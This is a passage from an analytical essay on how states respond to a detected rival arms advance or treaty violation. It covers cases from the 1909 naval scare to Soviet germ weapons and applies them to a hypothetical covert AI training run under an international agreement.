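Sputnik revealed what the Soviet Union could do, but it didn't prove that Soviet leaders had lied. Iklé expected proof of a violation to change how the injured country saw its rival's intentions, so a violation might provoke a stronger reaction than a scientific launch like Sputnik.

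In 1957 the public knew about Sputnik, but the reassuring evidence from U-2 flights was secret. With a covert violation, the reverse would probably be true. The government would have alarming evidence that the public had not seen, and it might have to reveal how it got that evidence to win money from the legislature. Eisenhower would not expose the U-2 even to save himself from a political crisis. A president who wanted a surge could make the same choice, and the legislature might then never learn enough to fund one.

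Finally, the Soviet lead left the United States time to respond. American bombers could still have destroyed the Soviet Union in 1957, so being second into orbit hurt American prestige without leaving the country defenseless. Programs that would take five or ten years to produce results were therefore still worth starting.

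## Military build-ups that answered an exaggerated threat

A government that discovers a rival's hidden advance usually learns of the advance before it learns its size. It has to choose a response while still guessing at the rival's lead, so it responds to the lead it fears. Britain in 1909 and the United States around 1960 both built up their arsenals against rival forces that turned out to be much smaller than their planners expected. The American decision in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb is a more mixed case, because the Soviet advance that prompted it was real. No treaty limited these weapons, so none of the rivals was strictly cheating, but the British accusation of 1909 came close to a charge of cheating.

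### The naval scare of 1909

Germany published its timetable for building battleships in its Fleet Laws, and British planners relied on it, much as a party to an agreement relies on the other side's declarations. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, began to receive reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule. The historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the Admiralty knew and how it interpreted that information.

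Britain had good reports that Germany was starting battleships ahead of schedule. On October 13, 1908, a Berlin newspaper wrote that two battleships of the 1909 program already had builders, although the contracts were not due until the following April. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the story within days. In early 1909 the Admiralty sent Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms company Vickers, to look at the shipyards. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship.

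This was frightening because of older reports about German industry. Britain had long been able to let a rival start first, because British yards could build more ships and finish them sooner. By 1908 Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, no longer believed this was true. He calculated that Germany could begin eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years, while the Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six a year. If Slade was right, Britain might not be able to catch up after a late start.

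The ships were dreadnoughts, the new big-gun battleships and battle cruisers that had made older ones obsolete. The forecasts of German strength in 1912 come from Seligmann, except for the one by Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Opposition, which The Spectator (1909) reported.

| Estimate | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Earlier British assumption, for spring 1912 | 13 |
| Admiralty, allowing for acceleration, for spring 1912 | 17 |
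| Admiralty, highest figure, for spring 1912 | 21 |
| Balfour, for July 1912 | 21 to 25 |
| Actual number, spring 1912 | 10 |

Germany did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914. Even the calm forecast had been too high.

The Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion from accurate facts. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised two contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price and expected the ships at the normal time. Neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because a single combine made almost all the armor plate and delivered it late. British visitors had seen the excellent factories but did not notice the bottlenecks.

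Tirpitz's explanation did little to calm anyone, since he had previously denied ordering ships in advance. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote: "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" A year later the Admiralty still could not check the German account. When asked in Parliament whether its own information supported the official completion date of April 1912 for the two ships, it replied that it could have no information about what would happen in 1911 or 1912 (Hansard, 1910).

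Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. The budget of March 1909 provided for four, with four more if required, and increased funding for new construction from £7.0 million to £8.9 million, according to the newspaper report *Navy Challenged*. Crowds and newspapers took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." That summer Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, confirmed the second four.

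The justification had shifted by the time McKenna made the statement recorded in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*. He cites new Italian and Austrian programs of four large ships each, counts just one German ship as laid down early, and says that British superiority in 1909 leaves no ground for alarm. He is concerned about the longer trend, since Germany had begun eleven large ships in three years and Britain eight. Five of the eight British ships were still unfinished when the supposed moment of danger passed in 1912.

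Tirpitz had expected Britain's naval lead to shrink. *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from his Imperial Naval Office, predicted that the German battle fleet would grow from one-third to two-thirds of the strength of Britain's. It argued that Britain could not expand as fast because it had many aging ships to replace and trouble recruiting sailors. For a while the plan seemed to work. After the small British program of 1908, Britain had twelve dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had ten, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

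The plan failed because Britain raised the money to respond. The Liberal government increased taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis, while the German government struggled to raise new revenue. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it began, though German naval leaders would not admit it.

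In his memoirs, excerpted as *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) recalls that the British at first dismissed his program because they thought Germany's budget too small for a first-class fleet. He does not mention that his office similarly underestimated Britain, whose small program of 1908 gave little hint of what it would spend once the British were frightened.

### The Soviet atomic bomb and the American hydrogen bomb

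In September 1949 a panel of American scientists concluded from air samples that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic bomb in late August. President Harry Truman announced the news on September 23. Informed scientists had predicted that a Soviet bomb was still years away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The United States had therefore first erred by underestimating the Soviet Union, which gave it good reason to distrust its next reassuring estimate.

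The argument in Washington soon moved to the hydrogen bomb, which no country had yet built. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Some scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory feared that the Soviet Union was already working on one. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Edward Teller urged the rapid development of a bomb 800 times as powerful as those dropped on Japan, and Senator Brien McMahon pressed Truman for a crash program.

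Scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb argued that it was too destructive to have real military value and that pursuing it would bring on a catastrophic arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, answered that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to build one, so the United States should build one first (*H-Bomb, Decision to Build* gives both positions). Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him, although he seems to have had little doubt about his decision.

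President Truman announced the hydrogen bomb program on January 31, 1950, and the same day ordered a review of national security policy in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The directive appears at the start of *NSC 68*, the National Security Council report that came out of the review. Washington knew only that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was possible.

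The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on November 1, 1952. JFK+50's *Truman Authorizes H-Bomb* (2020) dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to November 22, 1955, which gives the United States a lead of three years. The lead shrinks to nine months if we count a Soviet bomb of August 1953 that drew part of its power from fusion. The Joint Chiefs were right that the Soviet Union would build the weapon, but the United States built it first, despite its fear of falling behind.

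The Soviet test had much less effect on overall military spending. Despite pressure from Congress and the public, the administration kept its tight limits on the defense budget, and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson continued to trim the fiscal 1950 budget. The officials who wrote NSC 68 thought the country had reacted too passively to the Soviet threat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. They proposed a large build-up, which Truman had not wanted from them.

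North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and U.S. defense spending roughly quadrupled between fiscal 1950 and fiscal 1953. Most of that increase was due to the war and the wider fears it raised, since the United States had already known about the Soviet bomb for nine months without relaxing its limits on defense spending.

The effects of the Soviet bomb test and the Korean War are harder to separate in the hydrogen bomb program. Truman approved the program five months before the war, but on July 25, 1950, a month after the invasion, he asked the chemical company DuPont to build a new plutonium and tritium plant. The Nuclear Museum treats that request as the start of a vast expansion. The bomb test alone led to one urgent weapons program, much less than the national mobilization people sometimes attribute to it.

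### The missile gap

In August 1957, six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, that the two launches led the U.S. government to start or speed up about a dozen programs for strategic attack at once, in addition to the civilian programs that followed Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a coming Soviet superiority in ICBMs. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many ICBMs as the United States.

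In a once-secret history that Bird and Bird reprint, CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter compared the main American forecast with what the Soviet Union deployed. The forecast was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, approved in February 1960. The Air Force added its own higher figures for later years.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
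|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The agencies saw that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM and took this as evidence that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was unwieldy and needed enormous launch facilities. The Soviet Union based it at only one operational site and went on developing better missiles.

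Some analysts were puzzled at the time. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, yet there was no sign of them. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. This evidence was inconclusive because U-2 spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower was right that there was no missile gap, but his confidence also rested on incomplete evidence.

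The evidence improved quickly after August 1960, when the Corona program's first fully successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel working for Western intelligence, reported that the Soviet Union had only a handful of operational ICBMs. The agencies cut their estimate sharply that September. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favored the United States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

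Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had tried to create the opposite impression. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June, written after a study of Soviet public statements, treated this as fact. The boasts therefore frightened newspaper readers and also became part of the analysis on which the forecasts rested.

Khrushchev's claims would probably not have worked alone. They were believable because his engineers had just done two things that Americans had not. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) mainly blames the impression that real Soviet progress in missiles and space made on analysts, politicians and the public, and argues that the forecasts contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. Khrushchev gained some prestige and bargaining power for a few years, but the United States responded by building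 up its forces against missiles he did not have.

The American missile build-up continued after the exaggerated estimate behind it was corrected. In 1961 Carl Kaysen, an aide to President Kennedy, asked whether the planned force was too large, since its size was based on that estimate. He also worried about how the Soviet Union would react. Weapons and Warfare reports that his argument had limited effect and that a meeting that November set the number of ICBMs at 1,200, two months after the agencies had corrected their forecast. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles aboard 41 submarines.

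Another reason the correction came too late to matter much is that, by the time an estimate changes, factories have orders, services have plans and politicians have made promises. A cheater whose real lead turns out to be small can't expect the victim state to cancel the build-up it has started.

### Interests at home

One objection is that foreign threats were an excuse, and that governments built these weapons because industries, armed services and politicians wanted them. If so, a cheater can't expect its own conduct to affect a build-up much.

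There is plenty of evidence for such interests. In 1909 David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the reports of secret German building as "contractors' gossip". One early informant, H. H. Mulliner, managed a heavy-gun company and stood to gain from larger British orders. The historian Nicholas Lambert has argued that the prewar Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for budgetary advantage. The outcome also looks political, since the Admiralty first asked for six ships, the ministers who wanted to save money offered four, and the government ended up with eight. Sondhaus, who calls battleships the intercontinental missiles of their day, also stresses how heated the domestic debate over them became.

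Seligmann's reply argues convincingly that the Admiralty was sincere. Officials knew that Mulliner had an interest and asked for confirmation from an unprejudiced source. McKenna had come to the navy to cut its spending, and he risked his career by demanding more. The Admiralty's internal intelligence reports still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913, long after it had won the budget fight. But none of this explains why Britain settled on eight ships, which was probably due to public pressure.

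During the missile gap debate, the Air Force gave the highest estimates and had the most to gain from them. In one 1960 estimate, it expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. Even the Army and Navy figure was too high by a factor of more than ten, so rivalry between the services better explains why their forecasts differed than why all of them were too high. Opposition politicians used leaked figures against Eisenhower.

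The groups that benefited from each alarm had pressed their case before it, with less success. Britain's admirals warned against cuts in December 1907 but received only two dreadnoughts the next year. The U.S. Army had wanted to launch a satellite before Sputnik but was told not to. A violation gives such groups an argument they previously lacked. This makes the response larger and harder for the cheater to predict, because its size depends on who in the victim state already wanted to build.

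### Do arms races follow action and reaction?

A broader dispute is whether rivals respond to each other at all in the way the idea of mobilization assumes. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, spoke of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side built weapons in response to the other's. Paul Warnke, who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, concluded that unnecessary American weapons would bring only "a comparable response from the other side".

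The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction idea in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology" (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). If almost any military program counts as a reaction to some earlier one, the theory can't be wrong and explains little. Wohlstetter also argued that American forecasts of the Soviet force after the missile gap had mostly been too low, and that the United States had let its strategic spending fall while that force grew. These claims are hard to reconcile with the idea that the two sides matched each other step for step, and they are a reason not to treat overestimates as a general rule. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) revived his case to answer critics who say that new American weapons provoke others to build.

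Soviet behavior supports part of the criticism. Until the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defense than on strategic offensive forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). A government simply copying the United States would have built more bombers and missiles. In March 1963, with the American build-up well under way, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers. It predicted that Soviet leaders would look for other ways to offset American superiority, such as missile defenses. By the early 1970s, however, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

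Mobilization after detection requires only that one government sometimes does more because of what it has learned about another, not that arms races follow a general law. The British budget of 1909 and the hydrogen bomb decision are reasonable examples. Wohlstetter's criticism does apply to predictions of whether and how a government will respond. Truman knew about the Soviet bomb for months and still cut the defense budget, and the Soviet Union answered American bombers with air defenses.

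### Overshoot and false alarms

A detected cheater can lose more if the victim state overshoots, responding more strongly than the real threat requires. The cheater might hope to limit the response by showing that its lead is small, but the victim state now has good reason not to believe it. Fisher added his margin against lying in response to two early contracts. Proof that a rival had broken a treaty would presumably call for a wider margin.

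The same tendency makes false alarms dangerous. The calculation of the cheater's payoff earlier counted compliance as worth zero, which holds only if the victim state never punishes an innocent rival. Let *f* be the probability that a state keeps the agreement but faces a false accusation and the same response as a real cheater. With *C* as the ordinary cost of detection, *q* as the chance of a successful mobilization and *M* as the harm it does, the expected payoff from complying becomes

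−*f* × (*C* + *q* × *M*)

In the earlier example, with an even chance of successful mobilization, a cheater loses 80 if detected, and cheating has an expected payoff of −8. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent, complying also has an expected payoff of −8, so the threat no longer gives the state a reason to comply. Above 10 percent, the state does better by cheating, because it risks punishment even if it complies, and cheating at least gives it the weapons.

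Suppose overshoot doubles *M* from 100 to 200. Cheating now has an expected payoff of −38, and the false-alarm rate would have to reach about 29 percent to cancel the deterrent. But at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a state that complies expects to lose 13 instead of 8, so it has less reason to join the agreement. A bigger response deters better only if the victim state is good at telling cheaters from states that comply.

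A false alarm can also start a second round of arming. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the political scientist Samuel Huntington identified two dangerous moments in an arms race. The first comes when the challenged state responds, and the second when the challenger reacts to that state's belated effort to recover its position. An innocent state that sees its rival mobilize for no apparent reason may conclude that the accusation was a pretext and start the program it was falsely accused of having.

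The historical cases are imperfect evidence for this, since neither rival was entirely innocent. Tirpitz was openly building a fleet to challenge Britain, and Khrushchev himself claimed to have the missiles. The 1909 scare still shows how hard it is for an accused state to clear itself. Tirpitz's account of the early contracts was broadly true, and an inspection of the yards would have supported it. But the Schichau yard had refused Heath's requests to visit since August 1908, and Heath took the refusals as proof that Germany had something to hide.

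## When a violation is detected and no surge follows

American voters learned of Sputnik and of Khrushchev's missile boasts about as soon as their government did. But a few intelligence officers and ministers usually learn of a secret violation first. They may decide to tell nobody else, which would keep the legislature from funding a response.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious reason is to protect the source. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma". A government can use secret evidence to rally others against a violator, but publishing it may show the violator how the government got it. The violator can then change its communications, hide the site that a satellite photographed or arrest the informant. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, publishing American photographs of Soviet missiles brought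 President Kennedy strong support at home, but a CIA damage assessment the next year concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

One way around the dilemma is to give the evidence to an international body that can keep it secret. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing critical to verification, despite the risks for both sides. But this gives the evidence to inspectors rather than to voters and legislators, so it helps detection and sanctions more than mobilization.

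A government may also fear that exposing one cheater will lead others to cheat. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson describe two ways this can happen. Through what they call the pessimism mechanism, a state that learns how common cheating is may expect less disgrace if it cheats too. Through the threat mechanism, a state that learns its neighbor is arming may arm in self-defense.

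Their formal model has three players: a violator, a neighbor that can't see the violation, and an enforcer that can. In a simplified version, let *v* be the value the enforcer places on each state that complies, and *s* the small loss the enforcer takes if it hides what it knows.

| Situation | Enforcer's payoff if it publishes | Enforcer's payoff if it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would give in to pressure | 2*v* | *v* − *s* |
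| The violator would hold out, but the neighbor would still comply | *v* | *v* − *s* |
| The violator would hold out, and the neighbor would copy it | 0 | *v* − *s* |

Concealment pays only in the last situation, as long as *s* is smaller than *v* and the neighbor would not arm on suspicion alone.

Carnegie and Carson tested the model on thirteen secret nuclear weapons programs, using declassified American documents. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case American officials thought the program could not be reversed and that other states would seek nuclear weapons in response. By 1969, for example, Washington had concluded that Israel had a bomb. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states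 would seek their own bomb or ask for Soviet nuclear protection. That September President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden, though *The New York Times* reported on the arsenal the next year.

All thirteen cases fit the model, but there are reasons for caution. Carnegie and Carson concede that Pakistan's case has more than one explanation, and the chapter on protecting sources in their book draft uses Pakistan as an example of withheld intelligence. They also count private sharing with other governments as publicity, so a "publicized" program may never have reached the newspapers. None of the programs belonged to the United States' main rival. A victim state that catches its main rival cheating has more reason to speak out, because it needs support for its own response.

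### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing germ weapons. It had recently decided to build a program to make them, which became by far the largest in the world. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian work.

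In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died. The first report abroad appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city.

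The United States raised the matter publicly in early 1980, at a conference in Geneva on the convention. Moscow blamed infected meat. A State Department spokesman called this explanation "plausible", but senior officials later said they were not satisfied, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*

The argument lasted more than a decade. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he was not convinced. Analysts believed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat, but he saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that the convention allows defensive research, so even a leak of anthrax would not prove a violation. The failure of the Yellow Rain accusations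 probably added to Meselson's doubts, because those accusations came from the same intelligence agencies.

In July 1988 the United States was still sending the Soviet government questions about the outbreak. The Soviets replied and asked for more information on American laboratories with defense contracts, according to a State Department cable in the Meselson Archive. The next year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

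The accusation did not stop the Soviet program. After the accident, the Soviet Union had to give up making anthrax at Sverdlovsk, so it set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

### A defector and a private protest

Much stronger evidence arrived in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March.) Pasechnik described a huge program developing genetically engineered germs, and the British quietly passed his account to the United States. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that President George H. W. Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December. The two had to deal with the future of Germany, and Gorbachev was losing control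 at home. Bush may well have wanted to protect those talks, or the defector, but this is a guess from the timing.

On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors privately delivered a joint protest about biological weapons in Moscow. Secretary of State James Baker raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, during a drive to a monastery, and Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David. That August Shevardnadze answered from prepared talking points: "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

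The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and said so publicly in May. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk and changed his mind. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he published in *Science*, reports that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

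Pasechnik himself stayed out of the news for longer. The Spectator (1993) wrote in January 1993 that the British press had never before printed his name.

### Why the United States did not build germ weapons again

Better publicity would probably not have produced an American germ weapons program. Nixon had renounced such weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. Roberts writes that Washington saw little or no value in threatening to retaliate in kind and would not answer Russian violations by rebuilding its arsenal. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

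Rebuilding the American program would have broken the convention and might have encouraged imitators. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile poor countries would adopt germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On that view, Nixon's renunciation was partly a signal that the weapons were not worth having, and a new American program would have signaled the opposite. The overall Soviet threat was also fading by the time Pasechnik talked.

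The case is a good counterexample to the idea that detection always leads to a build-up, since the United States did not even restore its old program. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because Americans did not want the weapon. A country that had paused its AI development under an agreement would probably want to resume it.

### A secret mobilization in Moscow

The Soviet Union's behavior was closer to a surge. Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's renunciation. When the Soviet health minister toured former American germ warfare buildings in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

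This false belief was useful to people who already wanted a program. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, had colleagues who considered it useless. Zilinskas thinks the two men won the argument by pointing to what the Americans might be doing with genetic engineering. This account is partly a reconstruction because the official documents remain secret.

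A top-secret edict in 1971 was enough to create the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, without any involvement from newspapers or a parliament. Public exposure of a violation is therefore necessary for mobilization only where the people who hold the evidence don't control the funding. A closed government can mobilize on secret intelligence, even when that intelligence is wrong.

### Truman's announcement

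President Truman handled the secret Soviet atomic test of August 1949 very differently, although it broke no agreement. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the American detection system had already raised 111 alarms, all with natural causes. After the 112th, aircraft collected more air samples, two laboratories analyzed them, and American officials secretly consulted the British. On September 9, the director of central intelligence gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific (Burr 2019).

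Two weeks later, on September 23, Truman announced that an explosion had occurred. He said that Americans were entitled to know about atomic developments "to the fullest extent consistent with national security" (Truman 1949), but he did not say how the government knew, as the National Security Archive's *JOE-1* (2009) points out. In 1951 the government similarly announced another Soviet test but refused to give further details, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

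Truman could keep his methods secret partly because Moscow did not accuse him of lying. The Soviet news agency Tass replied that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947 (reported in Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held*). A state that wants credit for a weapon has little reason to deny having it, but a cheater usually has reason to deny a violation, and once it does, outsiders will ask to see the evidence.

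### Wallop's complaint

Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the intelligence committee, thought democracies generally ignored violations. His article "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" appeared in the summer of 1983, and the national security adviser recommended it to President Reagan. It is included in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

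Wallop adapted Iklé's 1961 argument. He wrote that unless the violator confesses, politicians doubt they can convince the public that a violation occurred, and those who backed the agreement fear looking foolish. A leader who declares a violation also has to propose a remedy, which will be expensive and frightening. While negotiations continue, it never seems a good time to accuse the other side, and allies give one another excuses to drop the subject. He cited Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

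The immediate dispute was about SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces that the United States never ratified. It allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile, and Senator James McClure accused the Soviet Union of testing two. Senator Joseph Biden replied that the treaty did not count the differences that made a missile "new" as a violation until after the missile's twelfth test, and the Soviet Union had conducted only three. McClure also alleged at least fifteen Soviet nuclear tests above a separate treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Biden cited geophysicists who thought analysts were misreading the seismic data. Wallop considered McClure's case more substantial but thought both men were quibbling while the Soviet arsenal grew.

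Biden's objections partly answer Wallop. A government should be slow to mobilize over a breach that its own experts dispute, and the false alarms of 1909 and 1960 show the harm that haste can do. Roberts, writing later, blames the poor quality of the debate on both extremes, those who treated cheating by dictatorships as inevitable and those who dismissed every accusation as an attempt to wreck arms control. He also notes that it became important to distinguish militarily significant cheating from breaches that only cast doubt on Soviet honesty. A government that responds mildly to a minor breach may be showing good judgment rather than weakness.

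Wallop's own article contains evidence against the idea that Americans were paralyzed. He writes that voters clearly rejected SALT in 1980, and that the United States was planning two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II. The Reagan administration was also increasing defense spending, which it could justify by the size of the Soviet arsenal without proving that any particular missile broke a treaty. But Wallop was right that declaring a violation hurts leaders politically, which helps explain why a government might withhold good evidence.

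### What separates a surge from silence

Where a government needs public support, five conditions seem to determine whether a surge follows a detected violation. News of the violation has to be visible. People outside the government have to believe the evidence and understand why the violation threatens them. There has to be a response that money can buy, and some group has to have a program ready to fund.

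| Case | Visible? | Evidence believed? | Threat easy to understand? | Could money buy an answer? | Group with a program? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large surge in space, smaller ones elsewhere |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | Once Truman announced it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hydrogen bomb program, but no general build-up until the Korean War |
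| Soviet germ weapons, 1979–1992 | Partly | Disputed until 1992 | Yes | Defenses only | Little sign of one | No matching program |
| SALT II disputes, early 1980s | Barely | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No build-up clearly due to the violations |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and some of the entries are judgment calls. The 1949 test met all five conditions and still led to only one urgent weapons program, so the conditions make a surge possible without guaranteeing one. A case can also meet some conditions but not others. In the SALT disputes, the armed services had missiles they wanted to build, but a difference in throw-weight, the load a missile can lift, is hard to explain to voters. Almost anyone can understand anthrax, but Washington had already decided it did not want the obvious reply.

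### A covert training run

Training an AI model happens inside a data center, without the flash or fallout of a nuclear test. A satellite can photograph the building and its power supply but not the calculations. One hall of chips could be serving customers while an identical hall trains a forbidden model. To tell them apart, an intelligence agency might need an informant in the project, intercepted messages or access to the computers. Governments are especially reluctant to reveal such sources.

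The cheater could also readily deny the violation by saying that the chips were doing permitted work or safety research, much as Soviet defenders could say that anthrax research was defensive. If the agreement capped the compute used in training, the public argument might be about how many calculations the project had performed, much like the quarrel over seismic readings. Independent scientists could see only part of the evidence and honestly find it unconvincing, as Meselson did in the 1980s.

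The public might therefore learn of the violation only when the cheater used or released the model. That would give people something they could see, like the Chinese model from DeepSeek that caused alarm in 2025, but by then the cheater would have finished training and its head start would have kept growing.

The remaining conditions are more favorable to a surge. Money can buy chips, data centers and engineers, though not instantly, and AI companies would have a strong commercial interest in resuming work. That interest would also make their warnings suspect, as happened with the arms manufacturer who reported secret German shipbuilding before 1909. The threat might be easy to understand if the forbidden model could attack computer networks, but much harder if the danger came from faster AI research.

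In the payoff example from the beginning, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of a successful mobilization passed about 37 percent. If the victim has an 80 percent chance of making the effort after exposure, and that effort has an 80 percent chance of succeeding in time, the chance of exposure must be at least 57 percent to reach that level. If the chance of exposure is only 30 percent, the overall chance of a successful mobilization falls to 19 percent, and the cheater goes ahead even though it knows its rival would respond strongly to public proof.

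An agreement could make exposure more likely by deciding in advance who will judge secret evidence. Inspectors who can protect intelligence could examine the evidence and publish only their conclusion, as Truman did in 1949, but with an authority that an accusing government lacks. Legislators would still have to trust the inspectors, and the cheater would still deny the charge. Some mobilization might also begin without public proof. A government could act on secret evidence by lifting the agreement's restrictions on its companies and letting them spend their own money, although the sudden change would be hard to hide or explain.

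Public exposure of a violation would matter more to an American response than to a Chinese one. Chinese leaders could order a larger program based on a secret report, as Soviet leaders did in 1971, while an American president who needed new money would have to persuade Congress. If the United States cheated, it would therefore have less reason than China to expect that silence about the violation would prevent a response. The United States would also have to worry about being falsely accused in a secret report that it never had a chance to answer.

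## How governments have responded to a rival's advance in AI

Commentators have compared several advances in artificial intelligence to Sputnik, from Japan's computer project of the 1980s to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The responses varied widely and included public spending, private investment, speeches by politicians, and restrictions on what the rival could buy. Only new spending, public or private, counts as mobilization.

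### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japanese officials presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo, and the ten-year project began in 1982. The government coordinated the country's computer makers. They hoped to build machines that could work out what a user wanted and then do it. They chose Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them.

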